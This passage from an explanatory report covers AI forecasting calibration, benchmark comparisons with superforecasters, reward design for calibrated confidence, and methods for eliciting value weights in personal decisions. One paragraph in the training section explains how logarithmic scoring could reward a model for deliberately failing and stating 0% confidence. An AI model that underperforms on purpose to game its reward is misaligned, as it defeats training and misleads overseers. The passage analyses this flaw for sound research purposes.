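Here p is the model's forecast and p′ is the corrected one. If a is 0 and b is less than 1, the correction pulls every forecast towards 50%. In the café example b is about 0.61, which turns 80% into 70% and 63% into 58%. On two quarters of Metaculus forecasts, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Many winners also capped their forecasts, for example at 97%, which limits the penalty when a bot has misread a question.

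A correction becomes less reliable the more the new question differs from the old ones. Applying the café correction to the man considering the heart drug would raise his estimated risk of a heart attack from 15% to 26%. If the 15% came from good medical records, this would be a serious error and could change his decision.

### Confidence in answers

Most calibration research on language models is about whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. This kind of calibration matters when an assistant looks up a base rate or does arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee good forecasts of events.

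In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study, committing to their main analyses before seeing the results. They gave 11 models six sets of questions, including trivia, law-school logic problems and reading comprehension, and asked them for the probability that each answer was correct. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time.

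The average combines very different results on hard and easy questions. Models were overconfident on the logic problems, where they averaged 58.6% correct. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were consistently underconfident. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, so that confidence falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier.

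The LifeEval test was designed to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. This task is closer to forecasting than trivia is, because even the best possible prediction would often be wrong.

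| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. They averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. All 11 models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The result still shows why a single correction for overconfidence is risky. A developer who lowered every confidence figure because models were overconfident on hard questions would make the figures on easy questions worse.

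There is direct evidence that the reasoning itself helps. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. They measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure was 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of it (a token is a piece of text roughly the size of a short word). It also rose on factual questions, even though longer reasoning didn't make those answers more accurate. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has to explore alternative answers before it can estimate its uncertainty. The model was still overconfident, as its average confidence in wrong answers fell only to about 80%.

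An alternative to asking a model to state its confidence is to use its internal probability for its answer. Michael and colleagues compared the two on three models and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. They also noted a problem with the comparison. Once a model's reasoning has ended with "therefore the answer should be C", it is almost bound to write "C" next, so the probability of "C" no longer measures how uncertain the model is about the answer.

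Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much such choices affect the comparison between a model's stated confidence and its internal probability. Across five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied the text before the answer when they read the internal probability. The gap in calibration error between the two measures averaged 0.304, and changing the preceding text shifted it by 0.287. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which measure was better calibrated. A claim that either measure is better calibrated therefore means little without the exact measurement procedure.

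Models also misjudge their chances of success at tasks they have not started. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming problems, and every model predicted more successes than it achieved. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine contracts in turn, earning $1 for solving a problem and losing $1 for failing. The researchers chose problems so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting a contract made sense only if the chance of success was above 50%, and overoptimistic models accepted too many. Their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances.

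Experiencing failure helped some models more than others. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly because they accepted fewer. But all the models still predicted success more than half the time. In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. So an assistant may be poor at judging whether it will prepare someone's tax return correctly, even if it can estimate the chance of an audit well.

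### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting systems improved rapidly in 2026. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are of two kinds. Some come automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

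The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts. In preliminary results on the questions from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

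The institute acknowledges a weakness in its comparison with people. Because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, they answered different questions from the newer systems, and the institute has to adjust for this statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a two-year-old human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound.

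Metaculus avoids the problem by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions. To compare them, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and, according to Wilson, −0.26 in the summer. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the summer.

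An assistant that answers without preparation may do less well than these systems. The best of Metaculus's simple bots, which searched the news and then ran a single prompt five times, came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so the gap may not last.

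Public benchmarks also give forecasters help that is usually unavailable for a user's own question. For each question taken from a prediction market, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecast is due, and even that older price is a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the price they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price would have scored 70.9.

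The World Cup study supports the same conclusion. Four leading models searched for news before each match and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. Matching a market would still be an excellent result for most personal questions, but no market exists for whether this woman's café will survive. ForecastBench's questions from data series are a better guide to what an assistant can do for her because, as with her question, finding records and working out base rates helps to answer them.

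Advice also depends on a harder kind of forecast. The man considering the heart drug needs two probabilities, one if he takes it and one if he doesn't. Alexander calls these conditional forecasts. He reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

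An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead about what a choice would cause. Suppose people who hire a business adviser before opening a café fail more often than people who don't. Those who hired one may have done so because they were already in difficulty. The forecast "if she hires an adviser, she is more likely to fail" could then be correct even though hiring one would help her. Randomised trials solve this problem for many drugs, which is one reason the heart-drug estimate is more trustworthy than most. For other choices, the assistant has to compare people who were in similar positions before they decided. Alexander describes a planned test in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe its effects.

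Both human and AI forecasters predict some subjects poorly. Alexander reports that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they estimated a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months. So if a student asks whether translation will still be a viable career in ten years, an assistant should give a wide range of probabilities, even if it forecasts elections well.

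### Training models to state calibrated probabilities

Developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one given with 10%. User ratings may make this worse, because people may prefer a model that sounds sure.

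Damani and colleagues proposed adding the Brier score to the reward. In their method, RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct answer at 90% earns 0.99, and an incorrect one at 90% earns −0.81. If the model has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

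p² − (q − p)²

It therefore gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right, and its reward rises with that chance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that Damani and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of proper scores, this kind of reward favours both accuracy and calibration.

Logarithmic scoring is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no limit, and it can score deliberate failure above an honest attempt. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. If it tries and honestly states 50%, its expected score is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, for a total of −0.19. If it deliberately writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0%, it gets 0. With the Brier score, the nonsense still gets 0, but the honest attempt has an expected score of 0.25.

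Newer methods build on this idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses both the confidence a model states during its reasoning and the confidence it gives with its answer, aiming to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. All of these methods depend on an answer key. They are useful for training a model to estimate whether it has solved an equation correctly, but they don't train it to predict whether a café will close.

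When a model forecasts events, developers can train it on the eventual outcome in place of the answer key. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes Foresight-32B, a small model trained on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. On Metaculus questions kept out of its training, it had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for a much larger model that had only received a prompt. The company Mantic trained an open model in a similar way until it performed as well on past questions as Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest models.

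Tests on past questions can overstate a model's accuracy, because its training data may include the outcomes or it may find them through search. Telling the model to disregard the outcomes doesn't work well. In one experiment, the Brier scores of models given this instruction differed by 52% from those of models that had not been exposed to the outcomes. The safest test uses events that have not happened yet, but a ten-year forecast of a man's heart attack risk then takes ten years to score. Developers can get faster feedback from forecasts over shorter periods, such as the risk of hospital admission in the next six months, but good calibration over six months might not carry over to ten years.

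### How fine the numbers should be

An assistant that estimates a probability of 58% could state it as "58%", "about 60%" or "more likely than not". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and replaced the exact probabilities with coarser ones that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which answers the complaint that numbers add only arbitrary detail in a field as uncertain as world politics.

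The expected Brier score gives a rough measure of the accuracy lost by rounding. If the original forecast is calibrated, moving it by d adds d² to the expected score, and a higher score is worse. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points moves a forecast by at most five points, which adds at most 0.0025. If an assistant instead uses only "unlikely", "about even" and "likely", and a listener takes these to mean 17%, 50% and 83%, some forecasts move by almost 17 points. That adds about 0.028, which is more than the 0.020 gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025. Even a rounded number therefore keeps most of the benefit of stating a probability numerically.

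The last digit can still be informative. A forecaster who hesitates between 10% and 15% may settle on 12%. She couldn't justify choosing 12% over 13%, but the number shows that she leans towards 10%. Similarly, if some runs give 10% and others 15%, an average of 12% shows that more of them gave 10%.

Models round their stated confidence heavily. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models that did not reason at length stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval answers, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the model Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one set of questions, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Someone using those figures to decide which answers to check could not rank most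 of them against each other. The researchers got finer and more useful figures by weighting each number the model might have stated by the probability the model assigned to it.

The closest counterpart to Friedman's study for models is *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which asked models to rate their confidence on scales from 0–5 to 0–100. Even on the finest scale, the answers clustered at round numbers. But this study, like Merdjanovska's, concerns confidence in answers, and nobody appears to have repeated Friedman's rounding test on models' forecasts of events. A researcher could easily do so by rounding ForecastBench's forecasts to the nearest 5%, 10% or 20% and scoring them again. ForecastBench publishes both its forecasts and the outcomes, and Dominus analysed 423,396 of the forecasts.

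Until someone does, an assistant can safely round most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points when it shows them, but it should do the arithmetic with the unrounded numbers. Very small probabilities need finer steps, because the heart drug's 1% risk of a serious bleed would otherwise round to zero. Differences between options also need finer steps. Rounding the risks of a heart attack without and with the drug to the nearest five points gives 15% and 10%, which makes the benefit look like five points when the estimate was three.

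## Setting the payoffs and value weights

A woman has three job offers and asks an assistant which one to accept (the figures are illustrative):

| Job | Salary | Commute each way | Paid holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| City firm | $80,000 | 60 minutes | 25 days |
| University | $68,000 | 30 minutes | 35 days |
| Local firm | $62,000 | 15 minutes | 30 days |

She already knows the facts in the table, so nobody has to forecast anything. The recommendation depends on the relative weights of salary, travel and time off.

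### Whose weights they are

For a personal decision like this one, the weights should be the user's own. She may state them, for example by saying that she would take a pay cut for a shorter commute. The assistant may infer them from what she has said or chosen before, but that is less reliable. If she complained about her commute when she left her last job, the assistant might conclude that she hates commuting, when the problem was one train that often ran late.

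In some decisions, the person asking is not free to set the weights. A judge who asks whether she may hear a case involving a former client cannot trade impartiality against convenience, because the rules of judicial ethics have already settled that. Professional standards can also help people who have no firm view of their own, as when a medical guideline recommends a drug for patients above a certain level of risk. But that threshold depends on somebody's judgement of how bad the side effects are compared with the illness, and a patient may disagree.

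If neither the user nor a profession supplies the weights, the model supplies them, even if it doesn't state them. Choosing the university over the city firm makes sense only if half an hour less travel each way and ten more days off are worth more than $12,000 a year. An assistant that recommends the university without mentioning this trade-off has made that judgement for her.

### When the user has given no weights

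The assistant can ask for weights, show the result under two or three sets of them, or declare a default. It is usually best to do the calculation before asking anything, because the answer may be the same for any reasonable weights. Suppose that on each consideration the best offer scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the remaining one scores in proportion. The university then gets 33 for salary, 67 for commute and 100 for holiday. Three sets of weights give these totals:

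| Weights on salary, commute, holiday | City firm | University | Local firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60 | 53 | 30 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50 | 57 | 40 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 20 | 67 | 70 |

Each job wins once, so the assistant needs to know more about her.

The assistant doesn't have to ask for percentages. It can ask, "Would you give up $12,000 a year for half an hour less travel each way and ten more days off?" Her answer decides between the city firm and the university, and she can give it without knowing what a value weight is. If she would rather not answer, she can still see from the table which job suits which priorities. The sets of weights should represent people with really different priorities, since three nearly identical sets would make almost any recommendation look safe.

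For small or reversible decisions, such as which printer to buy, the assistant only needs to state the default weights it used. It might write, "I based this half on price and half on print quality. I can change that if your priorities are different." This is honest only if the assistant actually used those weights, and researchers have tested whether models report their own weights correctly.

### Turning outcomes into payoffs

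Before weighting the salaries, the assistant has to decide how much each one is worth to her. The scores above treat every extra $1,000 as equally valuable, but the first few thousand might be worth more to her if they let her pay off a loan. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes a way to check this, called midvalue splitting. The person looks for the salary that divides the range into two increases she values equally. If she would accept the same amount of extra travel to go from $62,000 to $68,000 as from $68,000 to $80,000, then $68,000 should score 50 instead of 33. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, this raises the university's total from 57 to 65.

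States of health are harder to score because they have no natural unit. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, describe two methods that health researchers use. In a *standard gamble*, someone chooses between living with a condition for the rest of their life and taking a gamble, with probability p of perfect health and probability 1 − p of immediate death. Suppose death scores 0 and perfect health scores 100. If the two options seem equally good at p = 0.8, the payoff of the condition is

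0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

In a *time trade-off*, the person says how many years of life they would give up to avoid the condition. Someone who finds 17 years in full health as good as 20 years with the condition gives it a payoff of 17/20, or 85 out of 100. The same person may give different answers to the two questions, partly because the gamble raises the fear of dying immediately.

In the calculation for the heart drug, a heart attack and a serious bleed both scored 0, although many people recover from either. Suppose the man of 58 gives a heart attack 30 and a bleed 65. His expected health score is then 100 − 0.15 × 70 = 89.5 without the drug and 100 − 0.12 × 70 − 0.01 × 35 = 91.25 with it. The drug's advantage on health falls from 2 points to 1.75, so he should still take it. An assistant can also infer payoffs from comparisons between whole outcomes, as a system called DeLLMa does using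 a language model's rankings.

### Swing weighting

Asking someone how important salary is, out of 100, tends to get a poor answer, because she doesn't know how much salary the question is about. *Swing weighting* asks instead about specific improvements. For the three jobs it goes like this:

1. Write down the worst and best level on offer for each consideration. Salary runs from $62,000 to $80,000, the commute from 60 minutes to 15, and holiday from 25 days to 35.
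2. Imagine a job with the worst level of everything. It pays $62,000, takes an hour to reach and gives 25 days off.
3. Ask which single improvement, from worst to best, she would make first. She chooses the salary, and that move scores 100.
4. Ask which she would make next, and how much it is worth compared with the first. She gives the commute 60 and the holiday 40.
5. Divide each score by the total, which is 200. The weights are 50%, 30% and 20%.

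She can now check the weights by converting them back into money. An extra $18,000 a year scored 100 and the shorter commute scored 60, so if each extra dollar counts the same, she values the shorter commute at 60% of $18,000, or $10,800 a year. By the same method, she values ten more days of holiday at $7,200. If $10,800 seems far too much for saving 45 minutes each way, she should lower the 60.

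These weights apply only to the ranges in step 1. If a fourth employer offers $98,000, the salary range doubles from $18,000 to $36,000, so the move from the lowest salary to the highest should now score 200, while the other two scores stay at 60 and 40. The weight on salary rises from 50% to 67%, although she cares no more about money than before. A statement such as "salary counts for half" is therefore clear only if it specifies which salaries are being compared.

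### Errors in setting weights

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, uses a choice of car to show what happens when weights ignore how much the options differ. A buyer gives price a weight of 70%, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7.0 points. The most expensive, an Accord, gets only 3.0, even though it costs just $200 more and is better on the other three criteria. After Monat adjusts the weights for the narrow price range, price counts for 18% and the Accord wins with 8.2 points to the Cavalier's 1.8.

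In experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber (*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, 1993), people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when the attribute ranges changed. Monat reports an average adjustment of 0.34 on the study's index, where 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none. The error was smaller when the researchers estimated the weights by regression, a statistical fit, than when people stated the ratios directly.

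How people are asked for their weights makes a large difference to how well those weights reflect the range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. By Monat's account, the index of range sensitivity was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated trade-offs (how much of one good they would give up for another). Fischer's explanation is that the more a method makes people compare differences in value, the more they take the range into account.

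An index of 0.62 is better but may not be enough. With the weights adjusted that much, the car's price still counts for 51%, and the Cavalier still wins, 5.1 to 4.9.

Monat concludes that people naturally think in terms of general importance and proposes changing the scales to suit them. The buyer sets the ends of each scale from experience, without regard to the options on offer. For example, someone looking at televisions priced from $5,050 to $5,200 might score $4,000 as 10 and $6,000 as 0. The cheapest set then scores 4.75 and the most expensive 4.0, so the small price difference produces only a small difference in score. This prevents the worst mistakes, but the range still matters. With ends of $3,000 and $9,000, the gap would be 0.25 points, and price would count for a third as much. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on a range people had in mind intuitively were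 no better than weights for stated ranges. An assistant can avoid much of this trouble by asking how much the actual price difference matters to the buyer.

Weights also change when someone describes a consideration in more detail. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which people weighted three objectives, described in three, four, five or six parts. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that had more parts. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

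Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start by giving every item on the list equal weight and then adjust too little. With salary, commute and holiday on the list, each starts at 33%. If the assistant splits holiday into annual leave, public holidays and flexible hours, the list has five items, and those three together start at 60%. Jacobi and Hobbs use this idea to estimate the bias and correct for it.

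Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) question whether individuals behave this way. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, they point out that the evidence consists of averages over large groups, and that averages of weights drift towards equality however each person assigns them. The objection weakens the explanation more than the practical advice. Language models easily produce long lists of considerations, and an assistant that lists four aspects of pay and one of free time may unintentionally tilt the result towards pay. It can check by asking the user for one weight on pay as a whole and comparing it with the sum of the four weights.

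Trade-off questions can also distort the weights, because the starting figure can pull people's answers towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose the assistant asks which salary would make up for a 60-minute commute, starting from $62,000 and going up. The consistent answer for this woman is $72,800, but with anchoring she may stop at $70,000. That would value the commute at 44% of the salary range instead of 60%. Sun and colleagues tested for anchoring by asking 336 people questions about choosing an apartment, and found that it significantly distorted the weights. Combining trade-offs against the most important consideration with trade-offs against the least important one reduced the distortion.

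Swing weighting has a related problem. In work by Jafar Rezaei, cited by Sun and colleagues, people used swing weighting to estimate weights that the experimenter already knew, and they gave too much weight to minor considerations and too little to major ones. So no single question gives the true weights. An assistant can ask about the same trade-off from both directions and, if the answers differ, use the range between them.

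### When equal weights are good enough

When weights are hard to set, one option is to count every consideration equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this often works surprisingly well for prediction. He compared people's judgements with formulas that added up the same information. The table gives the correlation of each with the actual result, where 1 is perfect. The fitted weights come from a regression tested on new cases.

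| What was predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by fellow students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat the fitted weights twice. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes advises against relying on them without 15 or 20 cases for each predictor. Formulas built from the judges' own past judgements also did better than the judges. At Illinois these formulas reached a correlation of 0.50, but random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51, so the gain came from applying some set of weights consistently.

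Equal weights do well here because moderate changes in weights barely change the ranking. Take two standardised predictors, X and Y, whose correlation is r. One formula counts Y double and another counts X double. The correlation between the totals is

corr(X + 2Y, 2X + Y) = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When X and Y are unrelated, the correlation between the two totals is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. When the correlation between X and Y (r) is 0.5, it rises to 0.93, and the choice of weights hardly matters. Dawes notes that the result holds as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated. At r = −0.8, the two totals have zero correlation, so you can't use one formula's ranking of the options to predict the other's.

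Personal choices are often of this last kind. Before asking for help, people usually discard any option that is worse in every way, so the remaining options tend to be good on one consideration and bad on another. Here, the job with the highest salary has the longest commute and the one with the lowest salary has the shortest, so modest changes in the weights produced three different winners. Dawes's studies also had later grades or diagnoses to check the formulas against, whereas no future outcome can show that the woman should have weighted time and money equally if she cares more about time.

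Equal weights can still help a group that cannot agree on weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with one that stopped attackers better, but opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate bullets on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

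Much of the success came from separating the experts' facts from the policymakers' values. But the equal weights were less neutral than they look, because the ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. In effect, avoiding harm got two thirds of the weight and stopping power got one third. If the two harms had been listed as one consideration, each side would have got half. An assistant that offers equal weights as a default should therefore show the list of considerations they apply to.

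### Patient decision aids

Doctors and researchers have decades of experience helping people combine facts and values. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options, with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them. Assistants could do much the same for many other decisions.

The latest review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 people facing 71 different decisions. Stacey and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, compared the aids with usual care:

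- Knowledge rose by 11.9 points out of 100, across 107 trials.
- People were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, across 25 trials.
- They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, across 21 trials.

The evidence was strong for knowledge and risk perception (high certainty) and weaker for the fit with values (moderate certainty). Patients who used an aid also felt clearer about their values, and fewer of them left the decision to the clinician, but they didn't regret their decisions any less than other patients. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half.

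This is encouraging for explicit recommendations, but the aids combine information with help on values, so the results don't show how much the help on values contributes. Witteman and colleagues reviewed trials that tested this help separately. They call it *explicit values clarification* when people have to do something, such as fill in a worksheet or use an interactive website, rather than just being invited to think about what matters to them. Their review includes 33 articles and 43 such methods.

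The effect was real but modest. In the 11 trials that reported whether choices matched people's stated values, about four fewer people in every hundred chose against them. Patients also felt less conflicted about the decision. The methods that did best used people's ratings to calculate how well each option fitted them, which is close to what an assistant does when it multiplies scores by weights. Trials of open discussion did not show strong results, which Witteman and colleagues take to mean that an unhurried, high-quality conversation may be hard to achieve in practice. An assistant shouldn't assume that discussing priorities is enough.

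A series of experiments in the review shows that the method can matter. Participants imagined that they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. Rating the importance of each consideration made them feel less conflicted but did not bring their choices closer to their values. Dividing a fixed budget of points among the considerations did bring them closer, as did seeing a calculation of how well each operation fitted their values. Across all the trials, Witteman and colleagues found no significant advantage for methods that require trade-offs, as the budget does, so the trade-offs may not explain why it helped.

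They also warn that the results can be circular. Patients who are shown which option matches their ratings may pick it because it was presented as the match, and researchers will then record a choice that fits their values. Only 22 of the 43 trials clearly concerned decisions that people were actually facing, though some of those did change what people did. Among 742 pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean, using a decision analysis reduced conflict about the choice and led to more vaginal births. But a change in behaviour does not by itself show that the new choice suits the person better.

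*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would do better if they never had to state weights. It asked 282 people who had previously had other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and precise radiotherapy for early lung cancer. One group compared 12 pairs of invented treatments, and software inferred from their answers what mattered most to each person. Another group ranked six considerations, and a third did neither exercise. The comparisons did not make people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted, but their choices fit their values better than the third group's did.

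The improvement is hard to interpret because Yılmaz and colleagues decided to measure it only after collecting the data, and because they judged the comparison group's choices against the values the software had inferred but everyone else's against a ranking. The trials Witteman and colleagues reviewed suggest that the choice of method matters, since different methods left people with different ideas of what was most important. When an assistant infers that a user cares mostly about side effects, different questions might have led it to infer that the user cares mostly about survival. For an important decision, it is worth asking about values in two ways and checking whether the answers agree.

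### Criteria and weights proposed by a model

Decision aids take experts months to write, and each covers one decision. A language model can suggest considerations and weights for any decision within seconds. Two systems from 2026 do this with the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which people compare considerations in pairs. For each pair, they rate how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 to 9, and a formula turns these ratings into weights.

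The method includes a check for contradictions. If salary is three times as important as the commute, and the commute is twice as important as holiday, salary should be six times as important as holiday. Suppose someone says it is only twice as important. The consistency ratio measures how serious this is:

CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

Here n is the number of considerations, and λ is calculated from the table and equals n when all the answers agree. RI is the typical inconsistency of random answers, which is 0.58 for three considerations. In this example λ is 3.14, so the ratio is about 0.12. This is above the usual limit of 0.1, so the person should reconsider their answers. Passing the check shows only that the answers agree with each other. They may all reflect somebody else's priorities, and asking whether salary is "more important" than the commute still leaves out the range of salaries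 and commutes being compared.

In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had models carry out the whole procedure, from choosing the criteria to ranking the options. They tested it on 60 legal questions, such as how distinctive a trademark is or whether a judge's conduct was ethical. Law students had answered the same questions with the same method and also found it difficult. The researchers discarded 12 of the students' 20 sets of criteria and weights as invalid or inconsistent.

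The results depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3% of the 60 questions correctly with ordinary prompts and 78.3% when instructed to follow the full procedure. The best version, which divided the work among several automatically created agents, reached 81.7%, or five more correct answers than with ordinary prompts. Another version, with agents that the researchers had designed by hand, scored only 61.7%. The three smaller models did worse with every version of the procedure than without it, and one dropped from 68.3% to 36.7%. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably follow the steps more reliably.

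Choosing sensible criteria did not guarantee good answers. When another model compared the criteria from three versions with those of the students, it most often chose the criteria from a version that took GPT-4o-mini through the steps one at a time, but that version got only 70.0% of the answers right. Han and colleagues also had two of the models re-rank the top ten universities in two published league tables, with mixed results. Both tests have an official answer, so they are useful for checking whether a model can carry out the method. They don't show whether the weights would suit a particular student choosing a university, because neither test used a user's own values.

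CritLens (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for choosing products and hotels from customer reviews, gives users a much larger part in setting the weights. GPT-5.2 proposes criteria and compares them in pairs, and users can then add or delete criteria and drag the weights up or down. The system keeps each product's score on each criterion separate from the weights, so users can change their priorities without altering the evidence.

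Wu and colleagues had the model produce 117 comparison tables for 20 kinds of decision, and only 67 (57.3%) passed the consistency check on the first attempt. An automatic repair brought the rest within the limit by changing the comparisons as little as possible. This makes the tables consistent, but no closer to what any user wants.

In one trial, a procurement manager wanted printers for a team working from home. The model's criteria covered 59% of the material in the reviews. The manager noticed a cluster of complaints about clogged printheads and added a criterion for printhead reliability, which moved the second-place printer into first. People often discover what they care about only when they see a detail like this, so an assistant should let them revise the criteria after seeing the evidence.

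A second trial, on hotels in Paris for a business trip, went less well than Wu and colleagues suggest. The model had proposed distance to meetings, workspace in the room, meeting facilities and quick check-in as criteria. No review mentioned any of them, so the user deleted all four as inventions of the model. But executives may well care how far they have to travel to their meetings, and a map would have given the distance. The system had no data on these criteria in the reviews, which is a reason to check other sources before giving them a weight of zero.

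The scores have a similar weakness. CritLens rates a hotel's breakfast by averaging the overall star ratings of the reviews that mention breakfast. A guest who loved the hotel but hated the breakfast therefore raises the breakfast score, and choosing the weights carefully cannot correct that error.

Eight graduate students tried Wu and colleagues' system on imaginary purchases. They rated the weight controls highly, at 4.75 and 4.5 out of 5 on two of the questions, and one said the process was more convincing than getting a result directly from a language model. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues measured whether participants' final weights matched what they cared about or whether their choices fitted their values, so the main benefit that would justify such systems for personal advice remains untested.

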